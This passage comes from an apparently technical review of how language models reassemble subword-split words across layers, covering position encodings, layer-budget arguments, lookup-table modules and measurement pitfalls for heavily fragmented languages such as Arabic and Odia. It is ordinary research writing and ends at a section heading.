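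A head also has to find the right token to read from. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that part of the answer is visible in a model's weights, without running the model on any text. They analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2, in its smallest version with 12 layers. The input to that layer at position $i$ is the embedding of the token, $e_i$, plus a learned vector for the position, $p_i$. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ therefore splits into separate terms, of which the most relevant are

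$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{p_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j} + \dots$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are fixed weights of the head, and $\sigma$ is a scaling factor. The $e_i W e_j^{\top}$ term measures how strongly one token attends to another regardless of their positions, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

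For the token "iens", the strongest matches in head 7 among all 50,257 tokens were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", they included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so the same mechanism links the parts of names. Kamoda and colleagues then checked whether each head gave high scores to tokens that often come directly before the current one in web text. Head 7 scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other heads ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, and one mostly linked each token to itself.

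The two terms with only position vectors together concentrate attention on the last few tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, and the other rises and falls in waves. A head that also favours tokens that commonly form a word with the current one will attend to nearby tokens of that kind, as detokenization requires.

This analysis covers the attention scores in one layer of one small model, and it doesn't show that the layer fully reassembles the word. Busigin and Pinter's results suggest that it doesn't. In two larger versions of GPT-2, they copied the entire residual stream at the last token after layer 1 from a successful split into a failed one, and this closed only 2.3% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, the same patch closed 60.5%. GPT-2 seems to attend to the right tokens from the start but take several more layers to assemble the word. Kamoda and colleagues also leave open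 how a model avoids merging a complete word with whatever precedes it.

### How many layers it takes

To measure depth, Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap. They used pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as the four-token words ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. These pairs are the hardest case because the differing piece is furthest from the end.

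In Llama 2 7B, two-token words reached the 80% mark at layer 2 and six-token words at layer 6. The third token added about three layers, and each token after that added less than one. Distance from the end of the word also matters. Three-token splits reached the mark at layer 5 when they differed in the first piece and at layer 3 when they differed in the middle piece.

Long words are relatively easy to reassemble because the middle positions pass information along. Busigin and Pinter showed this by taking a successful split and replacing the residual stream at a middle position with the one from the paired split that failed. The token at that position is the same in both words, so any damage at the last position must come from information that the middle position had picked up from the first piece.

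Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window shifted roughly one layer later with each step to the right. Information from the first piece evidently moves along the word in stages. It also takes several routes, which can partly replace one another. Disrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The five-token drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from disrupting each position alone.

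Busigin and Pinter repeated the measurements in twelve models from eight families. Attention carried the information and the MLPs combined it in all twelve, but the number of layers varied a great deal. The best predictor was the way in which a model represents the order of its tokens. GPT-2 and other models with learned absolute positions add a separate vector for each position in the text, as in Kamoda's analysis. Rotary encoding, which Llama 2 uses, rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ are those vectors and $R$ is the rotation, the score becomes

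$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j,$$

so the positions enter only through the distance between them. A third method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows in proportion to the distance. These are the layers at which seven of the models reached the 80% mark:

| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
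| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise the difference as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. The two groups' ranges don't overlap at any word length in their data. For four-token words, all six rotary models reached the mark at layer 5 or 6, and the five models with learned positions reached it between layers 11 and 17.

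GPT-J and GPT-Neo learned from the same text and use the same tokenizer, yet GPT-Neo needs at least twice as many layers at every length, so neither the text nor the tokenizer explains the difference. Size doesn't explain it either, because Pythia 1B is about as large as GPT-Neo, was trained on the same text, and also needs fewer layers. Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with access to relative distance can pick out the preceding token in a single step, whereas a head with absolute positions must first compute which tokens are adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the position encoding.

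These depths can be a large share of the network. Pythia 1B has only 16 layers, so when it reaches the mark at layer 6 (counting from 0), it has used seven of them, or 44%. BLOOM, which was built to be multilingual, uses 18 of its 30 layers, or 60%, for a four-token English word.

The 80% mark shows when the last position has collected nearly everything the rest of the network needs to finish the word correctly. It doesn't show when the word is ready, because later MLPs may still be processing it. This probably explains why, in a model that reaches Busigin and Pinter's mark for two-token words at layer 2, Kaplan and colleagues could read naturally split words best at layers 5 to 7, and single-token words that had been split matched their own embeddings best around layer 15.

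Models may also differ in ways that these depth measurements miss. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, compared five model families and found three patterns in how the combined pieces come to resemble the whole word across layers. Models in which attention and the MLPs play the same roles may still combine the pieces differently.

### Words that the tokenizer always splits

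Busigin and Pinter tested only English words that also exist as single tokens, because measuring canonicity requires a whole-word vector for comparison. They therefore couldn't test words that the tokenizer always splits, which include rare words, technical terms, most names, and most of the vocabulary of heavily fragmented languages.

Naturally split words could be either harder or easier for a model. A model almost never sees "poor" as po|or during training, so the experiments test how it handles an unfamiliar split. It sees a naturally split word in the same pieces nearly every time, so it could learn that combination well. But tokenizers mostly split words that are rare in their training text, which gives the model few chances to learn them. The 22.6% of words that Kaplan and colleagues could never read out suggest that rarity does hinder learning, even in English.

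A split word could also score low on canonicity even if the model represents it in a different but equally usable form. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge this possibility, and the 24% agreement in the lowest fifth of splits is consistent with it.

They also averaged the early-layer vectors of successful splits and of failed splits, and used the difference as a direction that predicts success. They fitted this direction on isolated words in Llama 2 7B and applied it to other words in Wikipedia sentences, where it ranked a random success above a random failure 91% of the time. Researchers might be able to extend the work by calculating the same score for words that have no single-token form, although they would need another test of the model's behaviour to check that the score still meant anything.

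Some evidence comes from languages other than English. Kaplan and colleagues selected Arabic words that Llama 2 7B splits into several tokens and that passed the repetition test. They gave each word its own embedding, calculated from the vector at its last token, and briefly trained a small adjustment while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The model's next-token accuracy on Arabic text was 53.2%, compared with 53.5% before the change. When they instead used the average of the pieces' embeddings, accuracy fell to 21.1%. The assembled vector therefore contains something the separate pieces lack, at least for fairly common words that the model already handles well. In several other languages, Mehta and colleagues observed models merging pieces into longer and longer parts of a word from layer to layer.

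It is also unclear how well models reassemble words split into many tokens. Busigin and Pinter tested splits of up to six tokens, while a short Hindi word can take fifteen under byte fallback. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models can rebuild words even from single characters, so length alone need not prevent reassembly. However, the last piece of an English word often narrows down the word considerably, as "lder" does for "folder", while the last byte of a Hindi word is far less informative because the same byte also ends letters in other scripts. The model would have to gather almost all the information that identifies the word from earlier positions through attention, and no one has measured how many layers that takes.

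## The argument that fragmented languages run short of layers

If a model needs its early layers to put a split word back together, it has fewer left to process the word's meaning. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this argument about names in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. A model uses several early layers to recognise a common name that spans several tokens, and they argue that it could otherwise use those layers for reasoning. Harrasse and colleagues apply a similar idea to Arabic, where their models use the first layers to reassemble split words.

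Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. A model has a fixed number of layers, $L$.
2. Assembling a word of $k$ tokens takes $d(k)$ layers, and $d(k)$ grows with $k$.
3. Work on the word's meaning, including the activation of shared concept features, takes $s$ layers.
4. Preparing the output takes $o$ layers.
5. These stages follow one another without overlapping.

It follows that

$$d(k) + s + o \le L,$$

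so a language with a larger $k$ has fewer layers for everything after assembly.

This layer budget would establish a limit on what models can do only if $d$, $s$ and $o$ were the smallest numbers of layers that any model could manage with. The measured values of $d(k)$ only describe what particular models do after training, and nobody has comparable measurements of $s$ and $o$.

### The budget in numbers

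Assembly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B takes three layers (0 to 2) for a two-token word and seven (0 to 6) for a six-token word, by Busigin and Pinter's 80% mark. They did not test a 12-layer model, so the table's figures for that size are guesses, which assume either that assembly takes the same number of layers as in Llama or that it takes the same share of the network.

| | Assembly, 2 tokens | Assembly, 6 tokens | Left, 2 tokens | Left, 6 tokens |
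|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers (measured) | 3 | 7 | 29 | 25 |
| 12 layers, same number | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 layers, same share | 1.1 | 2.6 | 10.9 | 9.4 |

In the 32-layer model, the six-token word loses 14% of the layers that a two-token word has left after assembly. In the 12-layer model, it loses 44% under the first guess, that assembly takes a fixed number of layers, and 14% under the second. The argument is therefore much more worrying for small models if the first guess is right.

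The evidence is mixed on whether reassembly takes a fixed number of layers or a fixed share of them. Busigin and Pinter found that three Pythia models, with 16, 24 and 32 layers, all reached the mark at layers 3, 5 and 6 for two, three and four tokens, which favours a fixed number. Their two OPT models came closer to a fixed share, with the 24-layer model reaching the mark at layers 7, 10 and 11 and the 32-layer model at layers 10, 13 and 14. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also found a roughly fixed share for computation in general. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. In the 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues, Arabic reassembly took four layers, ending at layer 3, which lies between the two guesses.

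### Later, weaker or never

With too few layers, a concept might form later in the network but at full strength, form at the usual depth but weakly, or never form. The layer-budget argument directly supports only the first prediction.

The argument that a delay weakens a concept assumes that several layers build the concept in steps, so a late start leaves too few of them. For the concept to fail completely, the word would have to be completed too late for a necessary step. Suppose the MLP at layer 10 turns a word into the concept MILL. If the word is complete only at layer 12, that MLP has already run, and the concept won't form unless training has placed a second copy of the same step in a later layer. This could happen even in a model with plenty of idle layers.

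An experiment could tell the predictions apart by comparing translations that differ in token count, such as a one-token English word and a six-token Odia word. For each word, the experimenter would record how active the concept's features are at every layer:

| Prediction | Layer of peak activity | Height of peak | Result of amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms later | Higher | Normal | Little change |
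| Forms weakly | Normal | Low | Output improves |
| Never forms | No peak | Near zero | Nothing to amplify |

The experimenter would have to look at words one at a time, because averages over many words would be misleading. If the model formed full concepts for half the Odia words and failed to for the other half, the average would suggest weak concepts for all of them. The average curve would also be low and wide if every concept reached full strength but at different layers.

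The token "cat" may be a whole word or the start of "caterpillar", and a model can't distinguish the two until it processes the next token. Some concepts may therefore form only at that next token, and a measurement at the word's last fragment would wrongly count them as missing.

### How much depth assembly needs

Theory suggests that a model could collect the pieces of a word in very few layers. In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove that a transformer can predict each symbol from the previous $n-1$ with only one layer, if that layer has $n-1$ attention heads that each read one earlier position. A transformer with a single head per layer can do the same in $n-1$ layers by copying information forward one position at a time.

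A single head can also do better than one step per layer. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, describe a construction that works by doubling. In the first layer, each position adds information from the position before it, so it holds two tokens. In the second layer it reads from two positions back, where another two tokens are waiting, and now holds four. After $m$ layers it holds $2^m$ tokens, so collecting $k$ of them takes

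$$m = \lceil \log_2 k \rceil$$

layers. A six-token word needs three and a fifteen-token word needs four. With MLPs and layer normalisation included, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that three layers with one head each are enough for their whole prediction task, however large $k$ is. They also trained such models, which learned to use the previous eight symbols, the most they tried.

In theory, even tasks that look harder than assembling a word from its pieces need little depth. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study chains of $k$ lookups in which each result determines where to look next, and show that the depth an efficient transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of $k$. The pieces of a word are easier to find because they are in a row just before the current position.

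These proofs show what some set of weights could do, and they keep the number of layers low by using very wide vectors. The doubling construction allows up to $2k(S+1)+S$ numbers per vector for a vocabulary of $S$ symbols. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens and $k=6$, that is about 416,000 numbers, while the real model has 4,096. A real model has to compress the information, which may be part of the reason it takes seven layers instead of three. Besides collecting the pieces, the model also has to identify which word they spell.

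The measurements agree with the theory that depth grows more slowly than token count. In Llama 2 7B, the mark moves from layer 5 for three-token words to layer 6 for six-token words. A fifteen-token Hindi word would reach it at layer 7 or 8 if every doubling added one layer, or at layer 10 or 11 if every extra token added half a layer, as happens between four and six tokens. Both estimates are extrapolations from English words split in unfamiliar ways, so the real depth for Hindi could be lower or higher.

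### Overlapping stages and spare layers

The fifth premise, that the stages don't overlap, is probably false. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from an earlier study, which took a model's vector for "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" and translated it into text at successive layers. At layers 1 and 2 the text described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 Diana herself. The model had a meaning for "Wales" from the start and revised it as later layers added more of the name.

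If $v$ layers serve two stages at once, the budget becomes

$$d(k) + s + o - v \le L,$$

which leaves more room. But $v$ is probably smaller for the languages that need it most. "Wales" means something by itself, while the last byte of a Hindi letter doesn't, so a model has little meaning to work on until it has joined several tokens. By contrast, Harrasse and colleagues found that cleanly tokenized words could already connect to their translations at layer 0.

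The budget also matters less if models have layers to spare. Csordás and colleagues looked for spare depth in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using mathematics problems. They found that layers change the residual stream much less from around the middle of the network onward. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected what later layers computed, but it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction. The model also didn't use more layers for questions with more reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar underuse of depth across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

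Output uses half the network but may need much less. The late layers hardly depend on one another's results, so the model could probably do their work in fewer layers if it had to. If output did need half the network, $o$ would be very large, and Llama 2 7B would have 16 layers for assembly and meaning together. A two-token word would leave 13 of them for meaning, and a six-token word would leave nine. In a 12-layer model with the same assembly depth, only six layers would be available, and the six-token word would need seven for assembly alone. For a large model, the more plausible danger is therefore that a word is assembled after the concept step has run, when idle late layers can't help it.

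### Extra tokens as extra computation

A word split into more tokens also gets more computation. In a 32-layer model, a six-token word gets 160 more layer steps than a one-token word. The extra steps add parallel computation but no depth, because a layer can use only what earlier positions computed in the layers below it.

Processing tokens in parallel helps the model assemble words. Mehta and colleagues give the example of "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". The model forms "Lay" at the middle token in its first layer and "Layla" at the last token in its fifth. The model can also begin to work out a word's meaning at an earlier token when few endings are possible, as after "photosynth".

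The extra positions can help only to a limited extent. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network made almost no difference, except for a few near the very top. If Llama 2 7B behaves the same way, only about half of the 160 extra steps can help with the rest of the word, and the others mainly help predict the next fragment.

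### Replacing assembly with a lookup table

Cheng and colleagues tested the layer-budget argument by taking some of the assembly work away from the layers. Their module, Engram, is a large table of stored vectors. At position $t$, it uses the last two tokens and the last three as keys and retrieves a combined vector $e_t$. Leaving out some rescaling and a small smoothing step, it then updates the residual stream by

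$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha_t W_V e_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context.

A 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram outperformed an ordinary model with the same number of parameters and the same computation per token. It scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The larger gain in reasoning is what one would expect if Engram's table had freed some layers.

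To look for the freed layers directly, they recorded vectors at the last token of many names and compared the two models by centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method asks whether two layers treat the same pairs of examples as similar. If $K$ and $M$ are the tables of pairwise similarities in the two layers, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,M) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,M)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(M,M)}},$$

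where HSIC measures how strongly two such tables depend on each other. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary one. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and became less useful further up, which fits the idea that it replaces early work.

This is the best experimental support for the argument, but the table also stores facts, besides assembling tokens. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests, compared with 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had trained with the table on, so switching it off may exaggerate its role. Still, some of the jump from layer 5 to layer 12 probably comes from facts stored in the table. CKA is also a good measure of delay but a poor one of weak concepts, because the score stays the same if all the activations in a layer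 shrink by the same factor.

The experiment didn't compare fragmented languages with others. A table that covers three tokens would also help little in the worst cases, because under byte fallback three tokens make one Devanagari letter, and the layers would still have to assemble the word from its letters. Developers have begun to use the method nevertheless. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram tables at two depths, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar design. Comparing how much such a table helps in Odia, a fragmented language, and in English would test the argument.

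### Varying the depth of multilingual models

If layers are scarce, deeper models should be better at carrying knowledge between languages. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, using small versions of BERT, an early Google language model, each trained on two languages. They changed the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and concluded that depth was crucial to transfer from one language to the other. The number of attention heads mattered little, and even one head gave satisfactory results. The finding about heads counts slightly against the layer-budget argument, because a model with fewer heads should need more layers to collect the pieces of a word. If assembling words were the bottleneck, removing heads should reduce transfer.

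K and colleagues also found that splitting text into characters gave much worse results than splitting it into word pieces. This fits the argument, since the model has more tokens to assemble when it reads characters. But whole-word tokens also gave much worse results than word pieces, even though they need no assembly. Having too many rare tokens may hurt results as much as splitting words into too many pieces.

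In an older type of network, adding layers helped other languages more than English. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) tested how well encoders with one, three and five layers could judge whether one sentence follows from another. From one layer to five, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.7% in English and from 64.5% to 69.9% on average in the other languages. These networks read text in order and carry a state from one token to the next, so they can combine pieces of words without using up layers, and depth evidently helps transfer for other reasons too.

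Mehta and colleagues propose that small models assemble words less well partly because they have fewer layers. They tested four Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, on four heavily fragmented languages, adding to each model's vocabulary the words and word parts it could already assemble. These additions generally reduced token counts more in larger models, though the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. The larger models are also wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

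None of these experiments tests whether extra layers help most where words are split into the most pieces. One could test this by training shallow and deep models on the same text, each with a coarse and a fine tokenizer. If the argument is right, the harm from the fine tokenizer should shrink as the model gets deeper. ByT5, a model that reads bytes, is built on a related assumption and has most of its layers in the part that reads the input.

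### Turning a concept back into fragments

Fragmentation also makes output harder. To write a one-token word, the model's final vector only has to favour one entry in the vocabulary. To write a word of $k$ tokens, the model has to produce them in order, with probability

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_k \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(t_j \mid c, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}),$$

where $c$ is the preceding text. The first fragment often has nothing to do with the meaning. Llama 2 has to begin "northeastern" with "n", which also begins many unrelated words. The late layers therefore have to turn a concept into the start of a spelling.

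For each fragment after the first, the model has to work out how much of the word it has already written, recover the word it was writing and choose the next piece. But each fragment it writes becomes new input and gets another pass through all the layers, so writing a long word adds depth, unlike reading one. The choice also tends to get easier as fewer words fit the fragments already written. With byte fallback, the first fragment is easy to predict because all Devanagari letters start with the same byte, and the difficult choice moves to a later fragment.

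The number of layers a model uses for output isn't fixed. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (2020) describes multilingual models with different sizes of output embeddings, the vectors that a model compares with its final state to score each token. With larger output embeddings, translated sentences stayed close together up to a higher layer, although the last layer was always more language-specific than the one before. A model with more capacity at the output can evidently delay some of the conversion into a particular language.

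A model might therefore form a concept from Odia text but still fail to write the Odia word for it. Tests that use only Odia answers can't distinguish this from a failure to form the concept. Patching the concept from an Odia prompt into a prompt that calls for an English answer would test whether the model can form it from Odia text. To test whether the model can write the Odia word, the concept would be patched from an English prompt into one that calls for an Odia answer.

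## What is observed inside multilingual models

The 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues are useful for studying closely how a multilingual network handles split words. The four versions differ in how much of their training data is English: 90%, 70%, 50% or 20%, with the last balanced across languages. All four use the same tokenizer, whose 119,547 tokens were learned from equal amounts of text in each language, so if Arabic does better in one version than in another, the training data is the likely reason. A gap between Arabic and English within one version is harder to explain.

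### Arabic under a balanced tokenizer

Equal amounts of text did not lead to equal splitting:

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between token and morpheme boundaries (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Fragments without meaning | 89% | 58% |

The tokenizer cuts "reading" into its two morphemes, or smallest meaningful parts, "read" and "ing". It cuts the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", so the article "al-" shares a token with the first letter of the noun. Arabic and English differ in fertility by less than half a token per word, which is small compared with the gaps in many commercial tokenizers. The main difference is that a smaller share of Arabic fragments is meaningful, though most English fragments are also meaningless by the same count.

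Harrasse and colleagues used their transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace the features that contribute to a particular answer. In the Arabic graphs, features common to several languages still appeared in the middle layers, after the early layers had reassembled the words. They conclude that Arabic, despite its slow start, reaches the same shared space as the other languages around layers 5 and 6.

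That conclusion is probably right about the shared space, but the entropy score is weak evidence of when the space forms for Arabic. The score pools all the languages, and a feature equally active in four out of five already scores $\log 4/\log 5 = 0.86$. If most shared features became active for Arabic two layers later than for the other languages, the curve would dip slightly and could still peak in the same place. Detecting a delay would require a separate curve for Arabic.

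The paper's count of overlapping features isn't useful evidence either. The paper labels a feature as specific to a language if the feature is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. It reports that between 77% and 84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English. But a feature can meet the one-half threshold for two languages only if its sequences are split exactly evenly between them, so the overlap should be close to zero, and either the definition or the figures must be wrong. An earlier version of the paper reported, more plausibly, that English shares more features with French and German than with Arabic and Chinese.

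### Missing and weak concepts

Harrasse and colleagues then looked at prompts on which the models failed, including one that asked for the opposite of "men". The right answer depended on a group of features for men and women, which competed with another group that copied "men" from the prompt. In the version trained on 90% English, the men-and-women group was missing in Arabic, and it appeared once the English share fell to 50%. At 70%, no language except English activated the group strongly enough, not even German or French. Every version split the words in the same way, so these differences reflect the training data.

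The other prompt asked what football, cycling and baseball all are. The balanced version failed only in Arabic, and the paper attributes this failure to fragmentation.

To test whether weak features caused the failures, the experimenters strengthened them. If $v(f_i)$ is the direction that feature $f_i$ writes to the residual stream, they added

$$v_{\text{int}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i)$$

at the relevant layer, and tried different values of $\alpha$ until they found the most effective one. Strengthening a group called "Say Sports" produced the right answer in Arabic. For the question about men, they strengthened the men-and-women group and suppressed the copying group, and this worked in every example that had failed.

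Under the layer-budget argument, a concept that forms weakly should respond to this kind of amplification. But a vector that promotes the word "sports", if amplified enough, might also produce that word in a prompt about fruit. Without such a control, the result shows that the later layers can turn the concept into an Arabic word, but not that the model had partly recognised football. In the case of the missing group, the experimenters supplied the concept themselves.

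The natural strength of these groups is better evidence. English activated them more strongly than the other languages did, and the gap narrowed as the training mixture became more balanced, so a good part of it came from the data. The gap that remained in the balanced version could reflect lost layers, but it could also have a simpler cause. The paper measures the mixture in tokens, and at a fertility of 1.97 for Arabic and 1.53 for English, the same number of tokens contains 22% fewer Arabic words. The difference in content is smaller, because Arabic words often include an article or preposition. Fragmentation could therefore weaken a concept by giving the model less training on it, even in a network with enough layers.

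Harrasse and colleagues trained the models further (fine-tuning) and compared their features before and after. They report that fine-tuning strengthened weak features, including some in the late layers, and the links between them. Part of the original shortfall may therefore have come from difficulty producing the language. However, further training on a language rewards producing it, so it would probably strengthen the late layers whatever caused the shortfall. Fine-tuning also improved word assembly in the early layers for Arabic and German. The tokenizer had not changed, so the models could have assembled these words better with more training. For Chinese, assembly got worse, which Harrasse and colleagues tentatively attribute to memorisation.

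### The correlation between splitting and weak links

The paper's most direct evidence for an effect of fragmentation is a correlation of −0.82 between how finely a language is split and what the paper calls edge strength. This is the dot product

$$s = x^{(0)} \cdot g,$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the residual stream just after the embedding and $g$ is the direction that activates the group of features for the answer. Harrasse and colleagues read the correlation as a sign that fragments fail to activate concepts further up.

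$x^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding before any layer has run. The embedding of a whole-word token can already point towards the word's concept, but the embedding of "ad" can't point towards radar, because "ad" occurs in many different words. Edge strength would be just as low if the model assembled the Arabic word perfectly by layer 3. The correlation therefore mostly reflects how little meaning fragments have on their own. Taking the same dot product at the word's last token after layer 3 would be a far better test.

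The correlation is also based on very few languages, since the models cover only five. The paper doesn't report how many points it plotted. With one point per language, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.99 to +0.2, which includes zero. Plotting several prompts per language would add points but little information about languages.

The paper also gives two explanations for why Arabic is split so finely. The abstract attributes it to a tokenizer bias towards English. An appendix compares the shared tokenizer with tokenizers for single languages and finds ratios of 1.06 for Arabic, 1.03 for Chinese, 1.00 for German, 0.99 for English and 0.96 for French. These ratios appear to be the shared tokenizer's fertility divided by that of the single-language tokenizer. If so, a tokenizer trained only on Arabic would lower Arabic fertility only to about 1.86. The appendix concludes that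 the vocabulary is fairly allocated and that the structure of Arabic words causes the splitting. This explanation has better evidence than the one in the abstract. A larger share of the vocabulary would not have made processing Arabic much easier for these models, although a tokenizer that split words between morphemes might have.

The Harrasse models take four layers to assemble words that average two tokens. That is a lot, and current models may not need as many. The Harrasse models use learned position vectors, which Busigin and Pinter found are associated with slower word assembly than the rotary encoding now in common use.

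### Words assembled in steps

Mehta and colleagues looked for word assembly in a wider range of languages, half of them written in non-Latin scripts. They applied Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test at every token and every layer, with the prompt in the word's own language. They also accepted parts of words. For example, in a three-token word, the vector at the second token passed if the model wrote out the first two tokens joined.

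In languages from English to Gujarati, the beginning of a word usually became readable first, and the readable part grew to the right until it included the whole word at the last token. Models therefore store many word parts that are not in their vocabulary. This fits with how the middle tokens of an English word pass information along in Llama 2.

Passing this test shows that the model can recover a word's spelling, but not that it has formed the concept. The test is also generous, because success at any single layer counts. Some words may nevertheless fail because the model ignores the prompt, even though it has assembled the word. The Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters did worse than its size would suggest, and Mehta and colleagues examined 40 Gujarati words on which it and the 2-billion-parameter model disagreed. For about half of them, the larger model wrote reasoning text or made-up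 instructions at some layer, which the smaller model never did. The larger model had probably picked up this habit in a later stage of training.

### How token counts distort measurements

To compare languages layer by layer, researchers usually reduce each sentence to one vector. *DEPART* (2026), a study of performance gaps between languages, averages the vectors of the content tokens at a model's middle layer. Because it uses only one layer, it can't show when a concept forms. It records fertility $F$, the average number of tokens per word, as a separate predictor. If only the last token of each word holds the word's concept, the share of tokens that contribute it is $1/F$. Under the Harrasse tokenizer this is 65% in English and 51% in Arabic, and at a fertility of 5 it would be 20%. Averaging therefore makes concepts in a fragmented language look weak even if the last token of every word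 holds its concept at full strength.

Reading only the last token of the sentence avoids the dilution, but the result depends heavily on what that token is. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that it is often a punctuation mark. The paper reports better results from averaging when extracting vectors that represent a language as a whole, a signal that averaging preserves.

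Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, chose a compromise. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so, as *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) also notes, later tokens carry more information. Their average gives token $t$ of a sentence with $T$ tokens the weight

$$w_t = \frac{t}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} k}.$$

This corrects for a token's position in the sentence but hardly for its position in the word. Near the end of a sentence, the first fragment of a word counts almost as much as the last. Averaging over only the last token of each word would correct for this more directly, at least in languages that mark where words end.

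Methods that read out single tokens have a different limitation, which is that they miss words split into several tokens. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the vocabulary entries that score highest. It can show the English word "sun" in the middle of a network because "sun" is one token, but a Hindi word that takes fifteen tokens has no entry to list. The concept may then appear as an English word even if it is no closer to English than to Hindi. Work on Llama 2 by Wendler and colleagues (2024) did much to spread the idea that models use English as an internal pivot. According to Kargaran and colleagues, that work relied on single-token analysis. Restricting a study to words that are single tokens in every language avoids the false English reading, but it leaves out the words that fragmentation affects.

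Fertility also affects measures of how often a feature is active. If a feature activates only on a word's last token, its rate per token falls as the number of tokens per word rises. For example, if such a feature is active on one word in twenty in both English and Arabic, then under the Harrasse tokenizer it is active on 3.3% of English tokens and 2.5% of Arabic tokens. A 3% cut-off within each language would keep it in English and discard it in Arabic.

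The entropy score of Harrasse and colleagues is sturdier, because it counts sequences that contain at least one active token. Each sequence has 16 tokens, however, which is about 10.5 English words but only 8.1 Arabic ones. For a rare feature that responds equally often per word in both languages, about 22% fewer Arabic sequences will be active. The effect on the score is negligible. It would be serious in a language such as Odia, where 16 tokens under Qwen3's tokenizer hold roughly as much content as one or two English words. The table gives the score of a rare feature that the languages truly share equally, assuming that the languages other than the split one resemble English:

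| Languages that share the feature | True score | Measured, with Arabic as the split language | Measured, with Odia as the split language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| English and the split language | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

In the worst case, a feature that English and Odia share equally would look mostly English. Counting each translated sentence once, whatever its length in tokens, would remove this error. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) does something similar by reducing each text segment to one vector and counting the segments in which a feature is active, though the counts still depend on how it forms that vector.

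### Fertility and the layer at which languages align

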